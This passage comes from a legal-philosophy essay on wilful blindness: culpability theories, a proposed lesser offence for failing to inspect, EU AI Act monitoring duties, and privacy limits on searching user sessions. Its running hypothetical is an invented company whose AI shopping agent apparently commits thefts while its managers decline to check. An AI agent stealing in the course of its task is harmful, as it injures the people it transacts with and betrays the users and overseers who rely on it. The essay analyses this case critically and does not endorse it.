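But he also thinks it needs careful limits. Sarch quotes an example from Simons's earlier work in which Deborah is out for a Sunday drive within the speed limit. She is so callous that she would keep driving even if she believed the risk to other people was much higher than she thinks it is. But she isn't driving recklessly and has done nothing culpable, because what she would have done in other circumstances doesn't make her guilty now.

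A defender of the test could answer that a wilfully blind courier, unlike Deborah, has already done something wrong, and that the test only helps to decide how wrong it was. Another of Sarch's examples, which Agule describes, weakens this answer. A vandal is so malevolent that he would have committed terrorism given the opportunity. Like the courier, he has already done something wrong, but the law punishes him only for vandalism.

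The test also seems too lenient towards some people. Sarch describes Jeff, a kind of fox who could not bring himself to commit the crime with full knowledge. Because Jeff would have stopped if he had known, he passes the test and counts as less culpable than someone who knows. Yet he stayed ignorant so that his conscience would not stop him, which is a strange reason to blame him less.

### Yaffe's model

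The core case in Yaffe's *The Point of Mens Rea* (2018) is a person who could check without any burden and with no risk of a wrong answer. He refuses only because discovering the truth would make him stop, and he would then lose whatever he hoped to gain. Yaffe argues that this refusal shows exactly as much disregard for other people as acting knowingly does.

Yaffe's argument uses a simple model of expected utility, in which a person weighs each possible gain or loss by its probability. Let *s* stand for how much the person cares about a dollar of harm to others compared with a dollar for himself. If *s* is 1, he cares about both equally, and if *s* is 0, he does not care about others at all. We can't observe *s*, but we can infer an upper limit from his choices. Yaffe would give him the benefit of the doubt and assume that *s* equals that limit.

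Suppose a courier earns $1,000 for a trip that does $10,000 of harm if the car contains drugs. (Yaffe counts illegal importation as a harm here, even if nobody is hurt.) The courier thinks the chance of drugs is 50 percent, so the expected harm is $5,000.

| What the courier does | What the choice tells us | Upper limit on *s* |
|---|---|---|
| Drives, knowing there are drugs | 1,000 − 10,000*s* > 0 | 0.10 |
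| Drives with no way to check | 1,000 − 5,000*s* > 0 | 0.20 |
| Drives after refusing a free check | 1,000 − 5,000*s* > 500 | 0.10 |
| Drives after refusing a $50 check | 1,000 − 5,000*s* > 450 | 0.11 |

If the courier could check for free, he would have a 50 percent chance of finding nothing and earning his $1,000, and a 50 percent chance of finding drugs and going home unpaid. Checking would therefore earn him $500 on average and harm nobody. By driving without checking, he shows that he prefers an extra $500 for himself to sparing others $5,000 of expected harm. A courier who knows about the drugs and drives anyway prefers $1,000 for himself to sparing others $10,000 of harm, which is the same one-to-ten ratio.

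In the core case, the strength of the suspicion makes no difference. If the courier thinks the chance of drugs is only 10 percent, a free check is worth $900 to him and the expected harm is $1,000, so the limit on *s* is still 0.10. On this model, a person with a weak suspicion can be as culpable as one who knows, although courts require awareness of a high probability.

The result is less clear when checking costs money. Yaffe considers a $5 check where there is a 10 percent chance of a $1,000 harm. The check costs only five cents per dollar of expected harm, which he thinks is too little to reduce anyone's culpability. Sarch replies that the limit on *s* is still slightly higher than in the core case, so the proof no longer guarantees equal culpability. He accepts that the difference will often be trivial in practice. It can be large, though, when the suspicion is weak. If the courier thinks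 there is a 1 percent chance of drugs, the expected harm is only $100, so a $50 check raises the limit from 0.10 to 0.60.

Errors in the check also matter, but only if they are false alarms. If a free check wrongly flags a fifth of clean cars, the courier whose suspicion is 50 percent can expect only $400 from checking, and the limit rises to 0.12. If it instead misses a fifth of the cars that contain drugs, the limit stays at 0.10, because the check prevents less harm but also costs the courier less in lost fees, and the two effects cancel out. Yaffe therefore concludes that refusing to check adds less to culpability than knowledge does if the check can give false alarms, but not if its only possible errors are misses.

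Yaffe also thinks he doesn't need Sarch's duty to inquire, because his own argument depends only on what the courier was protecting by not looking. Sarch answers that they disagree mostly about wording, since by a duty he means only that failing to check when one should counts against a person. He adds that Yaffe, like him, must combine two wrongs, because a courier who refuses to check the car and then stays at home is not as culpable as one who knowingly carries drugs.

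Sarch's more important objection is that the model makes culpability depend on motive. If the fee for knowingly carrying the drugs doubles to $2,000, the limit on *s* doubles to 0.20, and the better-paid courier appears less culpable for the same crime. Criminal law does not treat a larger fee as a partial excuse. Yaffe could exclude the fee by arguing that the law does not recognise payment as a reason to smuggle drugs. But then a courier who knows about the drugs would need an *s* below zero, as if he would pay to harm people. If the fee were heavily discounted instead, the better-paid courier would still appear less culpable.

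Sarch does not consider the objection decisive, because Yaffe could reply that the law is wrong to ignore motives. The objection is also strongest when applied to the reward for the crime. Letting the cost of checking affect blame is much less odd, since most people would judge someone who avoided an expensive check less harshly than someone who avoided a free one.

### Questions for a developer

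These theories would lead a court to ask different things about the invented company, whose managers turned down the engineer's proposal to check.

Under the unrestricted thesis, the court would ask only whether the managers had a serious enough suspicion and deliberately passed up a reasonable way to find out more. Under Sarch's restricted thesis, it would also ask how bad that failure was, given how easy the check would have been and whether the law recognises any reason against it. Luban and Michaels would ask whether the managers would have kept the agent running if the engineer had confirmed the thefts. Yaffe would ask how much of what the managers stood to lose by looking was the cost of the check and its false alarms, and how much was income they would have given up if the suspicion had proved true.

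## Can a good reason for not looking reduce the blame?

Under Sarch's duty to inquire, Patty is less culpable only if the law recognises her wish to keep the peace with her son as a reason against checking his crate. Other writers take a motive-sensitive view, on which blame for wilful blindness depends directly on why a person did not look, or on whether there was a good reason not to.

A person's stated reason for not looking can differ from their actual reason, and both can differ from an available reason that could have justified not looking. Suppose a warehouse manager suspects that a customer's refrigerated boxes hold stolen vaccines, and leaves them sealed. His stated reason, which he gives to the police, is that he was respecting the customer's privacy. His actual reason was that he wanted to be able to say he had not known. The available reason, which never occurred to him, was that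 opening the boxes would have spoiled vaccines that patients needed. Writers who agree that the reason matters disagree about which of these to examine.

### Wanting a defence

Husak and Callender examine the actual reason. They point out that people rarely speak of wilful ignorance outside court, so ordinary usage can't settle what the term means. They ask instead what judges need it for, which is to convict people like Jewell of acting knowingly even if they lacked knowledge. The best definition is then the one that makes such convictions easiest to defend. On theirs, a person is wilfully ignorant of an incriminating fact if he meets four conditions:

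1. He suspects that the fact is true.
2. He has good grounds for the suspicion.
3. He fails to use reliable, quick and ordinary means of finding out.
4. He consciously wants to stay ignorant so that he can avoid blame or liability if he is caught.

The fourth condition does the most to distinguish wilful ignorance from recklessness. Under it, a person's failure to find out more "cannot be due to mere laziness, stupidity, or the absence of curiosity". A courier who suspects he is carrying drugs but can't be bothered to open the trunk is therefore only reckless, and a court should acquit him of a crime that requires knowledge.

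They do not claim that a bad motive turns ignorance into knowledge. In one of their examples, Smith and Jones each believe, on the same evidence, that a gem is a real diamond. Smith has no way to test it. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond would scratch it, but skips the test because he doesn't want to find out. Jones has no more evidence than Smith, so if Smith doesn't know that the gem is a diamond, neither does Jones. His motive can matter only by making him more blameworthy.

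The law professor Robin Charlow had proposed a similar four-part definition, which Simons quotes. The person must have very good information that the fact exists, almost believe it, deliberately avoid learning whether it is true, and do so with a conscious purpose of avoiding the criminal liability that knowledge would bring. Charlow's definition is narrower in two ways. It excludes Husak and Callender's tourists, who do not almost believe they are carrying drugs because they think the chance is a half or less. It also excludes a man who stays ignorant only so that he can tell his wife he had no idea. He could meet Husak and Callender's fourth condition because he wants to avoid blame, but he is not trying to avoid criminal liability, as Charlow's requires.

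Charlow argues that a wilfully ignorant offender is probably as indifferent to the criminality of his act as someone who believes he is committing a crime. This is plausible for a person who is already planning what to tell a jury, since he has thought about the crime and is going ahead, but much less plausible for the courier who can't be bothered to open the trunk. Husak and Callender add that people who stay ignorant to secure a defence can hardly complain that the law gave them no warning, since they do so because they know the offence exists.

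Even so, Husak and Callender doubt that everyone who meets their conditions deserves as much blame as a person who knows. They expect blame to vary with the facts, and they suspect that many wilfully ignorant defendants are less culpable because they are hired carriers with minor roles. They find it "barely possible to imagine" how the organisers of a drug operation could stay ignorant. That may be true of drug smuggling, but senior people in large companies can stay ignorant because others do the work. Because of their doubts, Husak and Callender propose a lesser penalty for people who fail to inspect.

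### Looking away for money

On these definitions, a person who avoids the truth purely for profit is not wilfully ignorant. They would exclude the man in Sarch's tax case, *Fiore v. Commissioner* (2013), who avoided the truth to get and keep clients. Sarch also cites *Jandro v. Ohio Edison* (1999), in which the Sixth Circuit described an employer who is virtually certain that harm is about to occur but looks the other way "in the interest of continuing the job".

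*Jandro* is the weaker example because the Model Penal Code counts practical certainty that a result will follow as knowledge, so an employer who is virtually certain of harm may count as knowing. Neither case was a criminal trial, and Husak and Callender could reply that they are defining a ground for criminal conviction, however judges use "wilful blindness" elsewhere. But that reply doesn't address blame, since an accountant who asks no questions because he wants the client's fees hardly seems better than one who asks none because he fears prosecution.

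A better reply is that the two motives often overlap. The accountant may expect to lose the client by finding out because he could no longer do the books without risking prison. If so, he values his ignorance as protection and meets the fourth condition after all. But he may instead expect the client to leave as soon as anyone asks an awkward question, or fear that his own conscience would make him resign. In either of those cases he may never have thought about the police, and Husak and Callender would then have to acquit him of any crime that requires knowledge.

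The head of CarCo, in Sarch's example, shows how the motives can mix. He preferred to spend money on a new headquarters rather than an investigation, which is different from wanting a defence. But he also told his advisers to avoid discussing the matter with engineers or scientists who might know about it, and that saved no money. A jury could infer that he wanted to be able to deny knowing. If he did, he would count as wilfully ignorant even on the narrow definition.

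Another possibility is to lengthen the list of bad motives. Sarch proposed two: wanting to preserve a defence, and wanting to protect or keep receiving the benefits of the suspected crime. He later came to think that motives should not count at the guilt stage. The second motive covers the accountant, but not obviously someone who refuses to look only because the check is expensive. A longer list also needs some principle for deciding what belongs on it. Simons suggests a broad one, that the defendant must have a "culpable reason" for not acquiring knowledge. He thinks a drug dealer's friend who fears violence if she investigates has a reason that is at most modestly culpable, even if her fear would not amount to a full defence of duress. This principle fits most people's judgments better than a single forbidden motive, but it leaves jurors to decide which reasons are culpable, and how culpable.

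Husak and Callender could also say that wanting a defence is only one way of being as culpable as a person who knows. Sarch answers that their account would then no longer explain when blindness is as bad as knowledge. It would also still imply that people who want a defence are as culpable as those who know, even when their circumstances justify not looking.

A general objection is that criminal law ignores motives. Husak and Callender can answer this more easily than most, because they rely on one specific purpose, and criminal law sometimes makes a specific purpose part of an offence. Burglary, for instance, typically requires entering a building intending to commit a crime inside.

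### The lawyer and the doctor

In *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, Hellman argues that the circumstances of a criminal defence lawyer and a doctor who treats pain justify their ignorance. Hellman assumes that the ordinary drug courier is culpable, and looks for a theory that explains why he is but the lawyer and doctor are not.

The lawyer suspects that her client will commit perjury if he testifies. Professional rules generally forbid her from offering testimony that she knows to be false, but suspicion alone does not oblige her to stop an accused client from testifying. She therefore deliberately avoids asking him whether his story is true. She seems as wilfully ignorant as Jewell on Husak and Callender's definition, because she has good grounds for her suspicion, could ask him, and stays ignorant partly to avoid punishment for presenting a lie.

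Hellman thinks the lawyer is justified. The case for the lawyer rests on her conflicting duties. She is supposed to learn everything that might help her client, keep what he tells her confidential, and be honest with the court. If she presses him until he admits that his story is false, she can't fulfill all three duties. Clients who expected their lawyers to press them would tell them less, and some innocent people would be defended less well. By not pressing him, she can present his account and leave the jury to decide whether to believe it. She does want to protect herself, but there is also a good reason for her ignorance that has nothing to do with her own safety.

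A doctor prescribes opioids to a patient who may be lying about her pain to get them. If the patient is reselling the pills, prosecutors may charge the doctor with knowingly distributing a controlled drug without authorisation, and rely on wilful blindness to prove knowledge. *Willful Blindness* cites two doctors whom courts found wilfully blind to patients' diversion of opioids. Ronald McIver was sentenced to thirty years and William Hurwitz to fifty-seven months.

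A doctor can't see pain, and patients often can't prove that they have it. A doctor who investigated every suspicious patient would discourage honest ones from seeking treatment, and her duties of loyalty and confidentiality also limit how far she may investigate. Hellman concludes that doctors may rightly lean towards believing their patients. Husak and Callender would also acquit a doctor who stayed ignorant purely out of trust, since her aim would not be to secure a defence. But if she trusts her patient and is also glad not to know more because she worries about prosecution, she might meet their fourth condition, even though she treats the patient in exactly the same way. The worry alone hardly seems enough to make her as blameworthy as a drug dealer.

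Hellman proposes instead that blindness is culpable when the decision to remain blind is not justified. In words that Sarch quotes, we should ask "whether there are good reasons for the actor to choose blindness", not which reasons actually moved the person. The courier has no professional duty to trust a stranger who pays him to drive a car across a border, and his ignorance benefits only the two of them, so his blindness is unjustified and he is culpable.

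Hellman also rejects Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan's simpler theory that wilful blindness is just a form of recklessness. Their theory allows for good reasons too, because a person is reckless only if the risk is unjustified. Hellman acknowledges that they could reply that the accused's right to a defence justifies the lawyer in risking perjury. But the lawyer's position is unusual, because she may present the testimony only as long as she does not know it is false. Her justification therefore has to cover staying ignorant as well as taking the risk.

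Professionals can have good reasons not to ask questions, but they can also be financially tempted not to, so their profession does not justify every refusal. Hinshaw's *Lawyers Don't Be Willfully Blind to Suspected Client Fraudulent Conduct*, a law firm's note, describes a Colorado ethics opinion on the rule that lawyers may not assist conduct they know to be criminal or fraudulent. The committee read "know" to include wilful blindness, and used the two-part test from *Global-Tech*. Hellman could accept this, because an accused person has a right to testify, but nobody has a right to a lawyer's help in carrying out a fraud. Sarch's *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017) goes further and proposes an additional rule for people who recklessly stay ignorant, because lawyers and accountants have strong incentives not to notice their clients' frauds.

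### A justification the person never considered

A second doctor might see the same patients and skip the same checks while suspecting that many of the patients are reselling their pills. He doesn't care if they are, and he wants to collect their fees and be able to tell the police he didn't know. There are good reasons to trust patients in pain, whether or not he thinks about them. If those reasons justify the first doctor's ignorance, it seems that Hellman must excuse the second doctor too.

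Hellman could reply that the two doctors are not in the same circumstances. Doctors have reason to give their patients the benefit of the doubt, but this reason weakens as the evidence against a patient grows. A doctor who believes, with good grounds, that he is mostly supplying dealers has little of the reason that protects his colleague. This reply deals with the most alarming versions of the case, but it doesn't help if both doctors have equally weak suspicions about the same patient and differ only in what they care about.

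Hellman could accept the result in that case. An honest patient benefits from not being interrogated, and she benefits just as much if her doctor is greedy. Criminal lawyers have a similar dispute about self-defence, over whether a man acts unlawfully if he shoots an enemy out of spite and it turns out that the enemy was about to shoot him. Anyone who thinks he acted lawfully will probably accept Hellman's verdict on the second doctor. Those who disagree could amend the test so that a justification counts only if the person was aware of it. This would exclude a doctor who never considered his patients' interests, but not one who knew about them and was indifferent. To exclude the indifferent doctor too, Hellman would have to require that he acted for the good reason, and would then again be judging people by their motives.

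Another difficulty is that a decision is either justified or not, while blame comes in degrees. Under Hellman's test, the drug manufacturer's "nearly justified" blindness is culpable, and so is the courier's, although the courier had no good reason. Sarch suggests reading Hellman as explaining only when blindness is culpable at all, not when it is as bad as knowledge. On that reading, the test identifies people who deserve no blame for their ignorance, but a court would still have to decide how much blame the others deserve. It would be natural to add that a better available reason reduces the blame further, even when it falls short of a full justification.

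### Equally bad motives

The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland holds that a wilfully ignorant person and a person who knows are equally blameworthy when their motives are equally bad. He considers their actual motives, but does not single out the wish for a defence.

In his main example, a stranger offers Will $2,000 to deliver a suitcase abroad. Will suspects that something is wrong but asks no questions. Noah accepts the same offer, asks, and learns that the suitcase contains weapons. If both simply want easy money, Will's ignorance doesn't reduce his blame. But Will might instead have kept quiet because he was lazy, confused, or unable to face the truth. Noah might want the weapons to do harm, not care whether they do, or know that he should refuse but lack the strength to do it. If Will is protecting a comfortable income and Noah is too weak to say no, Will could be the worse of the two.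 Whether blindness is as bad as knowledge therefore depends on the particular people we compare.

Sarch combines two wrongs, whereas Wieland considers only the motive behind the whole course of conduct. To measure how bad a motive is, he asks whether the person would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. Patty would have avoided a suspicious crate if her relationship with her son had been secure, so her motive is not very bad. Will's motive is worse if he would have taken the suitcase even without needing the money.

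This differs from Luban's test, which depends on what a person would have done with the truth. Suppose Patty is so afraid of losing her son that she would have carried the crate even if he had told her it held drugs. Luban would have to treat her as if she had known. Wieland would still count it in her favour that she acted under pressure and would otherwise have refused.

But the same leniency applies to people who do know. Suppose a second mother is certain that the crate holds drugs and carries it for the same reason as Patty. If she too would have refused had the relationship been secure, Wieland seems committed to saying that she is no more blameworthy than Patty. Yet Patty became a well-known example partly because she seems less blameworthy than a mother who knows. Wieland could reply that some motives are worse than others, and that a woman who knowingly carries drugs would probably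 give in to milder pressure as well. That may be true of most such pairs, but where it isn't, he must judge the two women equally blameworthy, which means that Patty's good motive reduces her blame but her ignorance does not.

Wieland's test would also be hard to use in a criminal court. He accepts that many drug dealers would not have broken the law in better circumstances, and few judges would treat that as a reason to acquit. But he is writing about how much moral blame people deserve, and leaves open whether the state has other grounds for punishing them.

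### Which reason each view examines

Husak and Callender, like Charlow, look at the actual reason, and for them only a wish to avoid blame or liability makes a person wilfully ignorant. Wieland also looks at the actual reason, but considers motives of every kind and compares them with those of a person who knows. Hellman looks at the available reason, whether or not anyone acted on it. None of them gives the stated reason any weight of its own. Husak and Callender would condemn the warehouse manager because he wanted to be able to say he hadn't known, and Hellman might excuse him because of the vaccines. The privacy reason he gave the police matters only if it was his actual reason, or if privacy was a good enough reason to leave the boxes shut.

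## Should refusing to look be a separate, lesser offence?

Even if a court decided that the warehouse manager with the sealed boxes deserves as much blame as a manager who knew about the vaccine theft, Husak and Callender would object to convicting him of knowingly handling stolen goods, because the statute requires knowledge and he did not know. They defend the lesser-offence view, which holds that his wrong was failing to check and that a legislature should make that a separate crime with a lighter penalty.

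### Punishing by analogy

Husak and Callender's objection comes from the principle of legality, under which a court may punish only what the law has already made criminal. Nazi Germany replaced it with a "principle of analogy". If no statute covered an act but the act deserved punishment, judges were to apply the statute that fitted it best. Lawyers usually invoke legality when it is unclear whether what someone did was a crime, but Husak and Callender extend it to the defendant's state of mind. A judge who accepts that a courier lacked knowledge, but convicts him because his blindness was the "moral equivalent" of knowledge, is also reasoning by analogy.

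They compare him with an assassin who shoots and misses. Many theorists think this assassin is as culpable as one who hits, since only luck separates them. But nobody thinks a court may therefore convict him of homicide, which requires a death.

A prosecutor could reply that "knowingly" is a less definite word than "killing". Judges have long read it to include wilful blindness, and a legislature that uses the word presumably expects them to continue. Simons sets this question aside, but remarks that courts have largely assumed, without examining the point, that their reading matches what legislators intended. Husak and Callender also limit their legality argument to people who don't know the truth in the ordinary sense. They hold that many people who refuse to look do know it, because the clues that put them off checking are evidence enough.

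Those others usually have fair warning, but Husak and Callender argue that the principle of legality also protects defendants from political pressure. The meaning of "knowingly" should not depend on how worried people are about a particular crime. Yet in *Jewell*, the majority supported its reading by citing Congress's wish to deal with the "growing menace" of drug abuse. That reason would have weakened once drug abuse stopped growing, and most surveys suggest that marijuana use peaked in 1979, three years after the decision.

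A legislature can remove the legality problem by writing wilful blindness into a statute. Congress did so in a 1988 law on the forfeiture of vehicles used in drug offences. To keep a vehicle, the owner had to show that the offence took place without the owner's "knowledge, consent, or willful blindness". Husak and Callender prefer this to stretching the word "knowingly", but still object that it treats wilfully blind people the same as people who know. The legality principle can't support that objection, since it requires only that a statute exist. Their case for a lighter penalty has to rely on their doubts about whether most wilfully ignorant people are as blameworthy as those who know.

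### An offence of failing to inspect

Husak and Callender propose a new statute that would require wilfully ignorant people to take reasonable steps to learn the facts. Suppose two couriers each suspect, with good reason, that their suitcase holds drugs, and leave it shut so that they can deny knowing. If one suitcase holds heroin and the other holds clothes, both couriers are guilty of the same offence under the new statute, because each failed to check. Husak and Callender admit that a prosecutor would rarely be able to prove the case against the courier with the clothes.

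This fits the idea that the wrong lies in not looking, but it is in tension with another part of their article. They are wary of possession crimes because possession is usually harmless in itself and the law punishes it only to prevent later harm. The courier with the suitcase of clothes also did no harm, and none would have followed. They would presumably answer that he is not innocent, because he was willing to carry drugs and took care not to find out whether he was.

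The statute would spare people who are merely reckless. Husak and Callender have in mind businesses that import legal goods from countries where drugs are produced. These importers must have realised that someone might hide drugs in a shipment, but they should not have to search every crate to stay out of prison. The statute spares them by covering only people who are wilfully ignorant on Husak and Callender's definition, which includes wanting to avoid blame or liability. A courier who leaves the trunk shut out of laziness therefore commits neither the old offence nor the new one. So the lesser offence still has a motive requirement. A legislature could drop it, but would then have to protect the importers through the word "reasonable".

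Jewell's case shows how much would depend on the meaning of that word. He testified that he had looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, and found nothing. When Husak and Callender consider whether the law should require someone like him to search for secret compartments as well, they answer only "Perhaps". Still, jurors may find it easier to judge whether a search was good enough than whether a man's ignorance was morally equivalent to knowledge.

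### Recklessness instead

Ira Robbins, a law professor, argued in 1990 that deliberate ignorance is recklessness and that legislatures should amend particular crimes to cover it explicitly, for instance by making recklessness enough for conviction. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan, whose theory Hellman rejects, go further in *Crime and Culpability* (2009) and treat even purpose and knowledge as forms of recklessness. They hold that culpability depends on how much risk a person believed he was imposing on others and on his reasons for imposing it. Neither approach needs a special category for people who refuse to look. A courier who could have opened the trunk and one who had no key would face the same charge, although the first might find it harder to justify the risk. Under Husak and Callender's statute, only the first would normally have breached a duty.

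Husak and Callender reply that legislatures required knowledge for a reason, most plausibly to avoid punishing innocent people. The first federal narcotics law, of 1914, did not require it, and in 1922 the Supreme Court upheld liability for people who did not know that what they had was a narcotic. After 1970 almost every state adopted a uniform act that punished only knowing or intentional possession. Accepting recklessness would put some innocent people, such as the importers, at risk of punishment again.

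The danger to importers is probably smaller than this suggests. Simons points out that the Model Penal Code requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave, as well as an unjustifiable risk. An importer who takes the usual precautions would be hard to convict on that standard. Simons sees some merit in using recklessness if the sentence is lighter than for knowledge. For some crimes he suggests two degrees, with the more serious one for people who knew.

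Two degrees would work only if jurors could tell them apart. In experiments Simons describes, some of which he helped to run, ordinary people applied the Code's definitions to short scenarios. They could distinguish purpose from knowledge, recklessness from negligence, and negligence from blamelessness, but they could not reliably distinguish knowledge from recklessness. Jurors would have the same difficulty with a separate inspection offence, because they would have to decide whether the courier knew about the drugs or only suspected, and his sentence would depend on their answer.

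### Suspending the doctrine

Simons thinks some version of the wilful blindness doctrine is justifiable in principle, but he concludes from hundreds of recent cases that courts apply it badly. Judges tell jurors to look for awareness of a "high probability" and almost never define it. Appeal courts often find mistakes in the instructions but almost never reverse the convictions. Simons also worries that the doctrine disproportionately affects Black and Latino defendants, because prosecutors often use it in drug cases, although it may also help them prosecute white-collar offenders who are good at keeping themselves ignorant.

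Simons therefore wants courts to suspend the doctrine until research shows that jurors can apply a narrow version accurately, consistently and fairly. He argues that judges who feel bound by precedent should at least limit it to defendants who wanted to avoid criminal liability or had some other highly culpable reason for not investigating. He acknowledges that, without the doctrine, judges might quietly loosen the definition of knowledge instead, which would make the same problems harder to see.

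Until a legislature acted, his proposal would be more lenient than an inspection offence. Where a crime requires knowledge and has no reckless version, suspending the doctrine would leave people who refused to look unpunished, whereas Husak and Callender would still convict them of some offence.

### The calculating avoider

Defenders of the equal-culpability thesis object that a lighter offence would help the people who least deserve it. In a 2012 tax case that Simons quotes, a federal appeals court warned against letting "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" hide behind ignorance they had arranged. Simons also describes *United States v. Goffer* (2013), an insider-trading case in which Goffer told a man he was recruiting that he was "better off not knowing" where the stock tips came from, because the man could then truthfully tell the government that he had no idea.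 Goffer joked that his source was a construction worker, and his associate Kimelman added that it was a guy fixing a pothole. The appeals court upheld the wilful blindness instruction that the jury received against Kimelman.

Suppose that trading knowingly on stolen information carries up to ten years in prison and failing to inquire carries up to two. Someone in Kimelman's position could choose the lesser crime by never asking, and so cut his maximum sentence by eight years. An impulsive trader who asks and then gives in to temptation would face the longer sentence, although he may be less calculating.

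Husak and Callender have a partial answer. The jokes about the construction worker are also evidence that Kimelman knew the tips were illegal, so a jury might convict him of the full offence without any doctrine of wilful blindness. But that answer wouldn't help convict someone who plans better and leaves no such evidence. A legislature could allow longer sentences for the worst failures to inquire. Judges would then have to decide, case by case, when a refusal to look is as bad as knowing, and the offence would no longer always be a lesser one.

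### Duties to look in the EU AI Act

A legislature can also require companies to inspect their models before they suspect anything. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for some AI developers. It applies to any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act).

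Article 72 covers providers of high-risk systems, mainly safety components of regulated products and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. SpringLex's *Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024) reproduces the original text, which requires a provider to "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how its system performs throughout its lifetime. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced a planned binding template with guidance due by September 2027. Providers must still have a monitoring system and a written plan, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms.

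The duty's start date is less clear. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 72 began to apply to some of those products. The earlier date is supported by the amendment, which explicitly postponed only three sections of the Act, none of them containing Article 72. However, the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that the amendment did postpone, so providers monitoring now would have little to check. Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt from them unless their design later changes significantly.

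Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations to have. These providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks from the models' development or use. They must also track and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers for breaching them since August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

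The 2026 amendment also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider can breach these bans without intending or knowing that its system produces such material. The provider is in breach if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must also correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

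| Rule | What the provider must do | Maximum fine for a large company |
|---|---|---|
| Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems after release | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 55 | Assess and reduce a model's systemic risks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| New bans | Prevent foreseeable illegal sexual material | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

In each row the higher of the two amounts applies.

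None of these rules makes the provider's motive part of the breach. Husak and Callender's account would require proof of a suspicion and a wish to avoid blame, whereas a provider can breach Article 72 without ever suspecting anything. A company with no log and no classifier might escape liability in an American court that looks for active steps to avoid the truth, but if its system is high-risk, the lack of monitoring is itself the breach. Reasons still matter, because words such as "proportionate" and "reasonable" allow a company to do less when there are good reasons for it, whether or not those reasons motivated the company, much as Hellman's test does. When national authorities set a fine, they must also consider whether the breach was intentional and whether the company gained money or avoided losses by it.

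The duties are narrow. An agent that shops for users is probably not a high-risk system. Article 55 would apply if its developer also built a large enough model, but "systemic risk" means large-scale harm, for example to public safety or fundamental rights, so a steady run of small thefts might not qualify.

The penalties are lighter than those for a knowledge offence in that nobody goes to prison and the company receives no criminal conviction, but the fines can be larger. A company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million for failing to monitor. The general US statute on federal fines caps a company's fine for a felony at $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. If a crime cost victims $36.5 million and earned the company no more than that, the cap would be $73 million.

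The European duties also leave the criminal law in place, whereas Husak and Callender's offence would replace it for people who refuse to look. The European Union's amending regulation expressly allows authorities to prosecute conduct that breaches the new bans, as long as they respect the rule against punishing the same conduct twice. A calculating avoider cannot count on only the lighter penalty where a duty to look exists alongside a knowledge offence.

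## Does protecting users' privacy excuse a refusal?

Suppose the invented company promised its users that no employee would read their sessions, and its managers cite that promise when they reject the engineer's proposal. Most users are innocent, including most of those whose sessions the classifier would flag. If the managers accepted the proposal, a stranger would read what those innocent users had bought, where they were travelling and whom they had paid.

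### No duty to search

American law gives this excuse some support, even for child sexual abuse material. Under section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*, an online provider must report this material as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining "actual knowledge" of it. Large providers that knowingly and wilfully fail to report it face fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones (U.S. Code as of January 2026). But under subsection (f), headed "Protection of privacy", the section does not require providers to monitor their users or the content of their communications. The Congressional Research Service (2022) confirms that no federal law requires providers to look for the material, although many choose to.

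Congress did not require providers to search for evidence of child abuse, so it is hard to argue that every developer must search private sessions for evidence of lesser crimes. A company could also point to the copyright safe harbour, which does not require sites to monitor their services.

The comparison has limits. Subsection (f) limits only the duties in section 2258A, so it doesn't protect a provider charged under another law. Privacy is probably not the only reason for it, because if the government ordered providers to search, courts might treat them as acting for the government and apply the constitutional limits on government searches. Most importantly, section 2258A is about material that users store or send, whereas the invented company's managers suspect their own agent.

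### How liability can lead to surveillance

A general duty to look would also have costs for people who have done nothing wrong. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *Tort Law vs. Privacy*, argues that negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they could reasonably have prevented, pushes businesses into watching their customers and employees. He explains the pressure with a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

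*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability that it would prevent the harm, and *L* is the size of that harm. As surveillance gets cheaper and more effective, *B* falls and *P* rises, until a business that does not watch people is negligent. Volokh's examples include criminal background checks. In 1968 a New York court thought a more exhaustive search into an employee's past would burden employers unfairly. Now that such checks are quick and cheap, courts often see failing to run one as negligent. He expects similar arguments about cars that could report their own drivers to the police for speeding.

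AI developers are an obvious next case because a model can read transcripts far more cheaply than a person can. Volokh also warns that the government can easily obtain surveillance data that private companies collect. A developer that searched every session for signs of crime would create a list of suspects, and most of them would be innocent if its classifier performed like the engineer's.

Lost privacy can count as part of the burden in the formula. Suppose the invented company's staff read every flagged session and prevented every theft the classifier caught. Each day they would prevent 495 thefts, worth $99,000 in total, and read about 10,000 innocent sessions. Leaving staff costs aside, the check is worthwhile if the intrusion on each innocent user is valued at less than $9.90. Some people would value it much higher, particularly if the sessions included medical purchases. Volokh discusses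 courts that have relied on privacy to limit what hotels, landlords and banks must do to watch their customers, and courts that have ignored privacy and left the question to jurors.

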